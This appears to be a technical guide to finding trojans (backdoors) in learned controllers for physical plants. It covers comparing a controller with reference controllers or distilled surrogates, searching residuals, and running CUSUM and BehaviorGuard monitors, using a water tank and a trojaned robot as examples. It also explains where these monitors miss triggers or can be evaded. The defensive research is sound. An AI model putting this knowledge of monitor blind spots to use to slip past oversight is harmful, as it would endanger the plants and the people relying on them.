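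With an independent simulator, the buyer can check whether a suspicious command does any harm. Clean reference models give a baseline for the scores. Reference models trained by the vendor may contain trojans themselves, so it is better for the buyer to ask for the training code and run it on its own machines. The buyer should also choose the random seed, because Goldwasser and colleagues planted their single-layer trojans by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A vendor that refuses to release its weights or training code to customers may still let an independent laboratory examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

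## Comparing a learned controller with a simpler one

A simpler controller for the same plant helps an inspector judge the suspect controller's commands by providing a command to compare for every reading. The simpler controller can be a classical reference controller or a readable surrogate fitted to the suspect controller. In both cases, the inspector looks for disagreements that nobody can explain.

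### Reference controllers

Most plants that had automatic control before neural networks used one of these:

- A PID controller adds three terms, which depend on the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing.
- A linear-quadratic regulator multiplies each state variable by a fixed gain. The gains minimise a quadratic cost of errors and control effort in a linear model of the plant.
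- A model predictive controller optimises a series of commands over a forecast of the plant and applies only the first of them.

The reference has to account for the plant's limits, or its commands will differ from those of any competent controller whenever the valve is fully open or shut. A model predictive controller that accounted for limits on the command's size and rate performed best in a comparison in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025). A PID controller also did well if it had anti-windup, which stops the accumulated error from growing while the actuator is at its limit.

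A PID controller's command depends on its history as well as the current reading. The learned controllers in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) therefore receive the error, its accumulated value, its rate of change and the previous command. An inspector comparing a PID controller with a network at a single moment has to give both the same history.

### Comparing commands state by state

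Differential testing, a standard method in software engineering, runs two programs on the same input and reports any difference. For controllers, let π′ be the suspect, κ the reference and D the set of all readings that the sensors can report. The inspector searches for

max over o in D of ‖π′(o) − κ(o)‖ − b(o),

where b(o) is an allowance for legitimate differences at reading o. A positive result is an unexplained difference. Each evaluation takes one query to each controller and no simulation.

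Trigger inversion requires the inspector to bar the search from changing the tank level. Subtracting κ makes this unnecessary, because the tank's old controller also opens the valve fully at low levels. The difference there is zero, so the search does not select those levels.

The level h still affects how visible the trojan is. At h = 0.5, the old control law, 0.3 − 7(h − 0.5), opens the valve to 0.3 and the trojan opens it fully, a difference of 0.7. At h = 0.4 both controllers open the valve fully, so the trojan is invisible. Above about 0.543 the old controller shuts the valve and the difference is 1. Holding the level at 0.6 and varying the other five readings therefore makes sense, because every input that hits the trigger then shows the full difference, although comparing with the old controller doesn't make a narrow trigger any easier to hit.

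Some differences in the controllers' actions have no physical effect. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) counts two policies as diverging at a state only if their different actions lead to different next states, and it ignores states that neither policy can reach. The first condition would exclude a lot of harmless valve flutter. Ignoring unreachable states is risky in a trojan search, though, because an attacker may be able to create conditions that neither controller would reach alone.

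### Comparing whole rollouts

An inspector with a simulator can also run each controller in its own closed loop, from the same starting state and with the same disturbances, and compare the results. Engineers call this conformance testing. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) uses the falsification tool S-TaLiRo to search over starting states and input signals for a pair of rollouts that differ significantly. The measure of difference has separate tolerances for time and value, so a tank that reaches the right level two seconds late need not count as a failure.

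Abbas and colleagues explain that checking the written requirements isn't enough, because a part bought from a third party may not allow formal analysis and much of a complex system's behaviour is never specified. Comparing the learned controller with a simpler one can catch unwanted behaviour that no requirement mentions. For example, the comparison reveals the valve-wearing trojan if the rollouts record the valve opening as well as the level.

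Feedback can hide a trojan from this kind of test. When cold inflow ends the tank's trigger early, the controller brings the level back to 0.5 long before a 300-second rollout ends. The inspector should therefore record the largest difference during the rollout, not only the final one.

Controllers without trojans can also produce very different rollouts. If one robot passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, they may be a metre apart for several seconds even though both drive well. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) runs each policy for k steps from a state where the two disagree and compares where they end up. Control then returns to the first policy until the next disagreement. Since both branches start from the same state, earlier differences don't accumulate.

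A learned policy can also do the search. *Play to Grade* (2021), which grades students' programs for simple games, trains an agent by rewarding it whenever a student's game behaves differently from a reference version. A similar agent could adjust the tank's setpoint and supply pressure to make two controllers produce different outputs. But it would miss a narrow trigger, as falsification does.

### Allowing for intended differences

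The main difficulty with using a simpler controller as a reference is that companies buy learned controllers because they behave differently. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) shows how large the differences can be without a trojan. It compares a rule-based controller with two learned ones on 400 states of a simulated fluid flow. The learned controllers' commands differed from the rule's by 0.29 and 0.34 on average, but from each other's by only 0.17. One learned controller came within 0.05 of the rule's command on 22% of the states. Disagreement also grew in states far from those the learned controllers usually visit, which is where an inspector would look for a rare trigger.

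The inspector can reduce intended differences by giving the reference the same goal as the network. If the vendor says the network saves money by filling the tank at night, the inspector can add the electricity price to a model predictive controller's cost. The reference then fills the tank at night too, and b(o) can be much smaller.

Other clean learned controllers can also serve as references, as the two in the flow study suggest. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much separate training runs of one algorithm differ by comparing every pair of the resulting policies on the same states. An inspector could train several clean controllers and flag any reading where the suspect's command lies far outside the spread of their commands. However, the paper uses states that its policies visit. The inspector would also have to measure the spread at rare readings,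 where it may be wide enough to include a trojan's command.

A threshold can also come from the suspect's own ordinary rollouts. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, call two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if

P(d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Y₁ and Y₂ are their rollouts under the same random input and d is the distance between them. They estimate ε with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses ranked past results. With 99 ordinary rollouts and δ = 5%, the inspector would set ε to the 95th smallest distance. Another ordinary rollout then exceeds ε at most 5% of the time. A regular habit such as filling at night is present in all the rollouts, so it raises the threshold and causes no alarms.

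This guarantee holds only for conditions drawn the same way as the original rollouts, and an attacker won't draw them that way. Qin and colleagues give a separate definition for inputs that someone might manipulate. It uses the largest distance over all possible inputs, and finding that maximum is the original search problem again. An inspector who searches thousands of rollouts for the largest distance will also find some above the 5% threshold by chance, so the inspector has to set the threshold by running the same search on clean controllers.

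Another method compares the controllers' returns and ignores how they achieve them. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a "challenger" agent on records of the tested agent's own rollouts and report a fault wherever the challenger's return exceeds the agent's by more than a threshold. The records come from safety tests that deliberately include unusual situations. If none of them includes the trigger, the challenger has no examples of the planted behaviour to copy. But with the threshold at zero, as in all their experiments, they found an average of 2,518 such faults in each of five simulated environments, two of which were walking or hopping robots with continuous commands. The study wasn't about trojans, so these were ordinary imperfections, and a search for a trojan could return just as many. A higher threshold would remove the small ones.

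A buyer can avoid part of the problem by ordering a controller that keeps the classical law and adds a limited correction. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* trains such controllers, which combine a 5-parameter PID part with a small network, for 118 parameters in total. The inspector can then test the network's output directly as a separate signal, and the limit on the correction restricts what a trojan in the network can do.

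### A trojaned robot and its original control law

The simulated robot that Younesi and colleagues attacked is well suited to comparison with a reference controller, because its network was trained to copy a known control law. The robot checks stock in a shop and has a motor on each side. The law sets its forward speed to 0.2 times the distance to the goal measured straight ahead, and its turning rate to 3 times the distance measured sideways. Younesi and colleagues recorded about 100,000 steps of journeys to 200 random targets under this law and trained a four-layer network on them.

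They then drove a test route with each controller and added up the distance from the current goal over time. The total was 57.84 for the cloned network before the attack and 54.82 for the original law, a difference of 5.5%. The trojan network has about 4,600 parameters, compared with the clone's 100,000. It multiplies both wheel speeds by a number m that is close to 1 in most places. Inside a 20 by 20 cm square around the charger, m drops to about 0 in one version, which stops the robot, and jumps to about 10 in the other.

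Younesi and colleagues did not test any detector on the robot, but their figures allow an estimate of what a comparison with the original control law would find. The robot normally follows a rectangular route and visits the charger only when it needs power. A test set drawn only from the rectangular route would miss the trojan, even with more laps or a stricter threshold, because none of its states would lie in the square.

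Even when the test includes the charger, an inspector who looks only at total tracking error can miss the stop. The robot stopped at (342, 346), about 9 cm from the charger at (350, 350). Judging by their size, the published totals are probably in metre-seconds. If so, the stop adds at most 0.09 to the total each second, and would have to last more than half a minute to match the honest clone's extra 3.02.

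Comparing commands inside the square is better, but the largest absolute difference may not come from the trojan. The original law slows the robot as it approaches its goal. When the goal is the charger, the law's forward speed anywhere in the square is at most 2.8 cm a second, so stopping the robot changes the speed by no more than that. When the goal is 3 m away, an ordinary 5% error in the clone's speed is 3 cm a second, and the search would rank that error above the stop.

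Dividing the network's speed by the law's speed solves this, since the ratio is near 0 or 10 in the square and near 1 elsewhere. The inspector should skip states where the law's speed is almost zero, because the ratio is meaningless there. Another option is to place the robot in the square and give it a goal 2 m away. The law's speed is then up to 40 cm a second, while the speed of a robot stopped by the trojan is almost zero. This works if the trojan responds only to position. The training labels suggest that it does, but the trojan network also receives the goal.

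| Comparison with the original law | Test set | Robot stops (m ≈ 0) | Robot speeds up (m ≈ 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Rectangular route only | Missed | Missed |
| Total tracking error | Route ending at the charger | Probably missed in a short test | Probably missed |
| Largest absolute difference in speed | All positions, charger as goal | Easily lost among cloning errors | Exposed |
| Ratio of speeds | All positions, charger as goal | Exposed | Exposed |
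| Final position | Journeys to the charger | Exposed, 9 cm short | May be missed |

The last row depends on how the simulated robot moves. Under the law, the robot covers 4% of the remaining forward distance in each 0.2-second step. At ten times the speed it covers 40%, so it may still reach the charger, but dangerously fast. The inspector has to compare speeds during the rollout to detect this.

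An inspector who did not know about the charger could still find the square quickly. On a 4 m by 4 m floor, the square would cover 1/400 of the area, so about 1,200 uniformly random positions would have a 95% chance of including at least one inside it. The inspector should look at the worst result rather than the average, because a few dozen bad states among 100,000 hardly change an average.

The accelerating version may also be detectable outside the square. Younesi and colleagues report an average deviation there of 0.034, as a fraction of the multiplier's range. If that range is 1 to 10, m was off by about 0.31 on average. Most of this deviation probably occurred close to the square, where the trojan network has to switch, so the area that looks suspicious may be somewhat larger than the trigger region.

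The robot is an easy case because its trigger depends on only two quantities and the network is meant to do exactly what the control law does. If a vendor sold a network because it drove better than the control law, the vendor would have good reasons for many of the differences between the two.

### Fitting a readable model to the policy

When no suitable reference exists, the inspector can make one by distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate the suspect controller. The imitation also copies the vendor's intended improvements, so it avoids the main difficulty with classical references.

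Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled networks into decision trees, which choose an action by asking a series of questions such as "is the level below 0.4?". Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree visits.
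4. Add these records to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

The third step matters because a tree makes small mistakes that lead it to states the network never visits. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a bad action would greatly reduce the return, which made the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, 769 nodes were enough for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 without the weighting.

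The weighting assumes a discrete list of actions. Bastani and colleagues also fitted a tree to a continuous controller for a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah. The tree earned a return of 4,014 against the network's 4,189 but needed 9,757 nodes. As *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, people can't work through the decisions of such deep trees unaided. A planted rule could therefore go unnoticed in a tree of that size.

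A decision tree that gives one fixed command at each leaf also imitates smooth control poorly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree's commands closely matched a continuous controller's when both received the same recorded states. But when the tree controlled the system alone, it rapidly switched the force back and forth.

Newer methods put a formula in each leaf. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space with conditions that can combine several readings, and fits a linear formula for each command in each region. It merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both nearly as well as separate ones. On a simple task where a car has to climb out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the network. The method worked on nine simulated control tasks with up to 17 state variables and six commands.

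On the tank, such a surrogate might recover the old controller's law in three rules, one for the fully open valve, one for the shut valve and one for the straight line in between. An engineer could check those rules in a minute, but approving the network on that basis would be a mistake, because a surrogate and its network can have different faults. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found a fault in one of their trees that the original network didn't have. With a trojan, the network has a fault that the surrogate lacks.

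### Fidelity

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate imitates its network. For discrete actions it is the share of test states where the two agree, as in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026). For continuous commands, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the mean squared error,

(1/N) Σₖ ‖π′(oₖ) − π̂(oₖ)‖²,

where π̂ is the surrogate and o₁ to o_N are test observations. A lower error means higher fidelity.

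Neither measure predicts closed-loop behaviour well. On Atari games, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports one surrogate that played badly despite a fidelity of 82.9% and another that played better than its original policy with a fidelity of only 54.7%.

Fidelity is even less informative about trojans. Suppose the tank surrogate has a typical error of 0.02 in the valve opening, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0004. If eight test observations in a million fall in the trigger region and the surrogate is wrong by 0.7 on each, they add about 0.000004 to the mean squared error, or about 1%. A surrogate that misses the trojan entirely would therefore get almost the same score as one that reproduces it.

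The fitting procedure tends to leave the trojan out as well. ORCAID groups the visited states into clusters and adds random noise to the cluster centres to get its samples. With the default noise of 0.15 and a centre at 0.5 for every tank reading, only about 16 samples in a million would fall in the trigger region. Those few might not get a region of their own, because ORCAID doesn't create regions that hold too few samples. It also drops a reading from a formula if doing so hardly increases the error, so outdoor temperature would probably disappear from the rules.

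Experiments on image classifiers show the same effect. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained student networks to imitate trojaned ones, using only clean images. Four conventional trojans worked 96% to 100% of the time in the originals and less than 1% of the time in the students. But trojans whose triggers were patterns that already occur in clean images still worked 95% to 99% of the time in the students, because the students kept seeing the planted response when they trained on those images. When Lee and colleagues removed the target class from the students' training images, the success rate of these trojans fell to zero.

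Students don't always lose the trojan. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), also on image classifiers, students kept most of it when their architecture was similar to the original's. A decision tree is built very differently from a network, so it is less likely to inherit behaviour it was never shown, but this is a guess based on results for other kinds of model.

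For a controller, the result should depend mainly on how often the trigger occurs in the data. If supply pressure passes through the trigger's range every hot afternoon, the surrogate may contain a rule that opens the valve for no good reason, and an engineer can find that rule by reading the surrogate. If the trigger never occurred, the rules will look normal and the evidence will be in the residual.

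### Searching the residual

The residual r(o) = π′(o) − π̂(o) is the part of the command that the surrogate doesn't reproduce. It is 0.7 at the centre of the tank's trigger region, with a level of 0.5, and stays around 0.02 in ordinary operation. Looking for large residuals is the same as differential testing with the surrogate as κ.

The large residual won't appear in ordinary logs, because the surrogate was fitted to them. The inspector has to query both models at rarer readings, such as uniform samples across the sensors' ranges, simulated heatwaves and combinations that an outsider could cause. The inspector can also search for the readings where the two models disagree most. *DHBE* (2023) does this with image classifiers. It trains a generator to produce inputs on which the student and the original disagree, while training the student to match the original on those inputs. Without a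 further restriction, the student learns the trojan too. An inspector should therefore save the disagreements as they appear and not keep retraining the surrogate until they are gone.

A clean controller can also have large residuals at readings outside the logs, because the surrogate had no data to fit there. In the tank's annual refill, the size of the residual depends on the type of surrogate. If the logs contain no level below 0.45, a tree with fixed commands might give its lowest region an opening of 0.65. The network opens the valve fully, so the residual is 0.35, which looks suspicious. A linear formula predicts an opening above 1, which is capped at 1, so its residual is zero. It matches the network only because the correct command happens to follow the line. To set a threshold, the inspector can fit surrogates to several clean controllers in the same way and measure their residuals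 at the same rare readings.

No published study appears to have tested surrogates on deliberately trojaned control policies. *BAFFLE* (2022), which plants trojans through the data sets that agents learn from, comes closest. It suggests that explanations of an agent's decisions might reveal unexpected patterns, or a suspicious sensitivity to small, specific changes in the input, but it does not test this. The labelled car controllers from TrojAI would suit a test of surrogates. Researchers could fit a surrogate to each controller on rollouts without the trigger, then check whether the largest residuals separate the trojaned controllers from the clean ones.

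## Watching a deployed controller for trojan activation

After deployment, a surrogate or reference controller can keep running alongside the learned controller while a monitor compares their commands at every time step. Nobody has to search for the trigger, because the monitor only has to respond to one that occurs. However, it must respond before the plant is damaged and raise few enough false alarms that staff keep paying attention.

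### Command residuals

The monitor needs a model of normal behaviour that gives an expected command μ(o) and a typical error σ(o) for each observation o. At time step t it computes the standardised residual

z_t = (a_t − μ(o_t)) / σ(o_t),

where a_t is the command that the controller issued. For the tank, suppose the model is a surrogate that has recovered the old control law, with a typical error of 0.02. At a level of 0.5 the model expects an opening of 0.3, so a fully open valve gives a residual of 0.7/0.02 = 35. A copy of the network would be useless as the model, because it would respond to the trigger in the same way.

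Many detectors for industrial plants instead predict the next sensor reading and look for prediction errors. That can expose falsified sensor data, but it would miss the tank's trojan. When the trojan opens the valve fully, the level rises as a plant model predicts for an open valve. The trojan changes only how the controller's commands depend on its readings. *SRLR* (2025) recovers this relation for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run much industrial equipment. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit recorded data.

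### Adding up small residuals

A residual of 35 needs no further statistics. A trojan that shifts the command only slightly can hide within the model's ordinary errors, but its residuals keep leaning in one direction. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up. It keeps two sums, both starting at zero:

C⁺_t = max(0, C⁺_{t−1} + z_t − k)

C⁻_t = max(0, C⁻_{t−1} − z_t − k)

The test raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sums fall back towards zero in normal operation. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the shift the test should detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) gives an alarm rule that requires both sums to cross the threshold, which looks like a misprint because a steady shift raises only one of them.

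In the example below, k is 0.5 and h is 5, and a trojan starts adding about 0.02 to the valve opening at second 3.

| Second | Residual z | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.4 (alarm) |

The test raises an alarm at the eighth altered command, although no single residual exceeds 2.1. JMP, a maker of statistics software, publishes a table of the average number of samples before an alarm, both for this test and for one that checks each sample alone. The row for zero shift gives the average interval between false alarms.

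| True shift, in standard deviations | Each sample alone | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

### False alarms per day and time to damage

One false alarm every 465 samples is acceptable in a factory that measures a part every hour. At one sample a second it means 186 false alarms a day. Fortunately, the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. A standard approximation gives these figures for k = 0.5 and one sample a second:

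| Threshold h | False alarms | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 186 a day | 10 seconds |
| 10.2 | One a day | 21 seconds |
| 13.6 | One a month | 28 seconds |

The owner can compare these delays with the time the plant takes to reach damage. With a threshold of 13.6 and a level of 0.5 at the start, the tank has plenty of time:

| What the trojan does | First residual | Alarm after | Overflow after |
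|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the valve fully | 35 | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| Holds the valve at 0.4 | 5 | About 3 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Holds the valve at 0.32 | 1 | Less than 28 seconds | 58 minutes |

When the trojan holds the valve still, the residual grows over time because the model predicts that the valve will close as the level rises. The third alarm should therefore come sooner than the previous table suggests.

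Published delays for industrial attacks are similar. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports an average of 12.3 seconds for attacks on a single point and longer delays for coordinated ones. A 12-second delay would be short enough for the tank but probably not for a robot arm. The delay also depends on the sampling interval. If the tank's monitor received a reading only every 30 seconds, ten samples would take five minutes, and a fully open valve would flood the tank after the third sample.

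### BehaviorGuard

*BehaviorGuard* is a runtime defence designed specifically for trojaned policies. It uses the probabilities that a policy assigns to its K possible actions. From clean runs, it records the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of each action's probability. At each time step it then computes a drift score,

BDS_t = ½ Σₖ ((p_{t,k} − μ_k) / (σ_k + ε))²,

where p_{t,k} is the current probability of action k and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a policy normally gives three actions average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities change to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the drift score is ½(16 + 6.25 + 2.25) = 12.25. Its average in clean runs is 1.5.

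The method judges a whole run by combining its average drift score with its density tail, the share of time steps with unusual drift scores. It estimates how densely the scores are distributed and counts a score as unusual if its density is below the 5th percentile for clean runs. It then standardises both quantities against clean runs, adds them and divides by √2. A run whose result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs is flagged as potentially trojaned, so about 5% of clean runs should raise a false alarm.

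A separate rule intervenes during the run. It marks each time step whose drift score is above the 95th percentile of clean scores. Whenever the last five steps are all marked, it replaces the controller's action with probability 0.5. The replacement comes from a list of the most typical clean action at each time step.

The five-step rule would remove most false alarms if the errors were independent. At one step a second, five errors in a row would start about once every 39 days. But unusual readings in a plant tend to last. If each marked second has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the rule intervenes about 280 times a day, even though 5% of seconds are still marked. Waiting five steps can also be too long for a fast machine. When the trojaned shop robot that Younesi and colleagues built speeds up, it covers 40% of its remaining forward distance in each step, so after five steps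 it has covered 92% of the distance that remained when it sped up.

The AUC was above 0.90 on all the Atari games tested. The table gives average game scores for Atari and win rates for the two-player robot games. The last three columns show results with the trigger present.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 404 | 571 | 518 |
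| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 653 | 952 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,631 | – | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo-Humans | 33.0% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.9% | 18.8% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

The differences were larger for attacks designed to keep rewards looking normal, which weaken BIRD and SHINE because both rely on unusual rewards. A score of 0 means no improvement over the undefended policy, and 1 means full recovery to its performance without the trigger.

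| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Rewards kept within limits | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Sequence of patches, single agent | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequence of actions, team of agents | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

*BehaviorGuard* also took less time, 35 minutes in total against 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 for SHINE, because it doesn't retrain the policy.

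Some of this recovery is surprisingly good. The defended Breakout agent scored higher with the trigger than the original agent did without it, even though about half the actions still come from the triggered policy when the method intervenes. The others depend on the time since the game began, not on where the ball is. The paper attributes recovery above 1 to "regularization effects" but doesn't test this explanation. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly on a plant where a badly timed command does harm.

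### Were the robot games scored as continuous control?

The paper describes its two-player robot games as a continuous-action setting, but its conclusion leaves continuous-action policies to future work. In the supplement, the formula for these games again sums over K action probabilities, and the procedure for correcting actions picks the most probable action. But a robot that outputs joint forces has no fixed list of K actions, and the supplement doesn't explain whether the researchers divided the forces into ranges or obtained the probabilities in another way.

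For these games the supplement adds a third quantity, the average change in the density of drift scores from one step to the next. With it, the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, and the method detected 88% to 92% of triggered cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection fell to between 45% and 52% without it. The good results therefore depend on a quantity that responds to interaction with an opponent. A controller that sets the valve opening on a tank has no opponent, so these results are weak evidence about how well the method would work there.

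### A drift score for continuous commands

The score can be adapted to continuous commands, though nobody appears to have tested the versions below on trojaned controllers. The original score compares every action with one overall average, so a tank refill would look like a trojan because the valve is rarely fully open. These versions instead compare each command with an expected command μ(o) that depends on the readings, so a refill looks normal as long as the model covers low tank levels.

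Some policies output a mean m and standard deviation s, and draw the command from a normal distribution. A natural measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expected distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

D = ln(σ/s) + (s² + (m − μ)²) / 2σ² − ½.

If s equals σ, this reduces to ½((m − μ)/σ)², the same form as one term of the original score. With σ = 0.02, moving the mean from 0.30 to 0.34 gives D = 2. Keeping the mean at 0.30 but cutting s to 0.002 gives D = 1.8, so the score also rises when a policy suddenly becomes much more certain. The score loses this extra information if the policy uses the same s for every reading, or if the vendor's program returns only a command.

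For a policy that outputs one command, the score becomes D = ½z². With several commands, the monitor can add their scores, although this ignores any correlation between their errors. Squaring discards the direction of the residual, so a monitor should keep the signed sums as well. The signed sums alone would miss the valve-wearing trojan, whose residuals alternate between about +5 and −5. Each sum rises by 4.5 in one second and falls back to zero in the next, so it would never reach the alarm threshold of 13.6. The squared score is about 12.5 every second, compared with a normal average of 0.5.

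A CUSUM can accumulate these scores too. *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this with an anomaly score for industrial networks, subtracting the score's normal average at each step. Subtracting only the average gives the sum no downward drift during normal operation. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 5 would then give a false alarm about every 38 samples. Subtracting a further 0.5 at each step would raise the interval to about 930 samples.

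PolicyGuard is an alternative that already works from observations and commands alone. Guo and Huang score a step before the run ends by joining the history so far to the later parts of recorded clean runs. They score each combined run and average the results, leaving out the extremes. Against one recent attack on Pong and Breakout, the method detected 75% to 80% of triggered steps with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. At one step a second, that would be about 8,600 false alarms a day. Applying a CUSUM to the scores might reduce the false alarms enough to make the method usable.

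Guo and Huang also tested an adaptive attack in two of the robot games. The attacker chose harmful actions that the detector scored as normal, then trained the agent to take them when triggered. With up to 40% of the training data poisoned, the agent didn't learn the trojan. With more poisoning, its ordinary performance fell and the detector's scores rose. This is encouraging, but it covers only one way of training the trojan, and a vendor wouldn't need to train the trojan at all if it wrote it into the program as ordinary code.

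### Changes that look like a trojan

Normal operation often changes after engineers collect the data for a monitor, and this can cause false alarms. Suppose the staff raise the tank's level setpoint from 0.5 to 0.6. The controller now holds the valve at 0.3 when the level is 0.6, but the old model predicts that the valve will be shut. The residual is 15, which triggers an alarm immediately. Adding the setpoint to the model's inputs solves this if the logs or a simulator cover the new value.

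The effect of worn equipment depends on the controller. If scale in the valve reduces its flow by 10%, the valve must open to about 0.333 to balance the outflow. The old control law commands this opening once the level falls to about 0.495. The command still matches the law, so the residual stays at zero. A PID controller would instead bring the level back to 0.5 and hold the valve at 0.333. A model that doesn't take the accumulated error as an input would predict 0.3, so the residual would show a lasting shift of 1.7 standard deviations.

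Noisier sensors can also cause false alarms. If the residuals become 50% more variable, a CUSUM with allowance k = 0.5 and threshold h = 5 raises a false alarm about every 36 samples instead of every 465. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) found that CUSUM's allowance had to be recalibrated for each noise level, while a competing detector, PASAD, needed only a new threshold.

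The published run lengths are for independent residuals, but a surrogate's residuals are rarely independent, because the same modelling error persists while the plant stays near the same readings. Engineers can predict each residual from the previous one and test only the remainder. This restores independence but weakens the signal. If successive residuals have a correlation of 0.9, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.23 standard deviations after the first sample. In JMP's table, even a slightly larger shift of 0.25 takes 139 samples to detect on average, compared with about 10 for the full shift, so improving the surrogate would help more than refining the test.

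A retuned policy needs a new model, since its commands are supposed to differ from the old policy's. It also needs a new inspection, because the update could contain a trojan. The owner can run the old and new versions on the same recorded readings and ask the vendor to explain any large differences.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, show why it is risky both to let a monitor refit itself continuously and to leave it unchanged. They tested five detectors on data from three industrial test facilities. On SWaT, a small water-treatment plant, they set thresholds that only 1% of normal training data exceeded. But for four of the detectors, 78% to 80% of later normal readings exceeded them.

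Shi and colleagues then refitted each detector's model of normal behavior every hour from a 12-hour window, pausing when alarms were frequent. One detector's AUC on another facility, WADI, rose from 0.45 to 0.79. On SWaT, the AUC of the detector that had needed no update fell from 0.89 to 0.52. Updating can fail because data from a long attack gets included in the refit as normal behavior. Averaged over all 15 combinations, the AUC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with them. It reached 0.809 when only the detectors whose residuals had been high for most of the recording were updated. A monitor in service couldn't apply that rule in the same way, because it used the whole recording. For a trojan monitor, it seems safer to have an engineer approve each update.

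### Detection rates on a real plant

Detection rates measured in a simulator may not carry over to a plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, ran 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real liquid-sodium test loop. He added the same kinds of disturbance to both, including altered sensor readings, commands and setpoints. With one decision every 30 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, and 1% gives about 29. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged at the 0.1% rate.

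| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Small, plausible setpoint changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Replayed earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

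The classical statistical methods did better overall, but no single method was enough. One of them measured only how fast each signal changed, so it did no better than chance at detecting a constant offset and ranked signals frozen at a false value as less suspicious than normal ones. For the same reason, it could miss a trojan that holds a valve still.

These disturbances weren't trojans and didn't adapt to the detectors. Blakely added them to recordings, so the controllers couldn't react to them. The plant was in steady operation for 96.4% of the recorded segments, with no start-ups or shutdowns. A plant that changes state often would probably produce more false alarms.

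### After an alarm

The Simplex architecture is the usual way to act on an alarm automatically. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that isn't fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the learned one does. The tank's old controller would work as the safe controller, even though it uses more expensive electricity.

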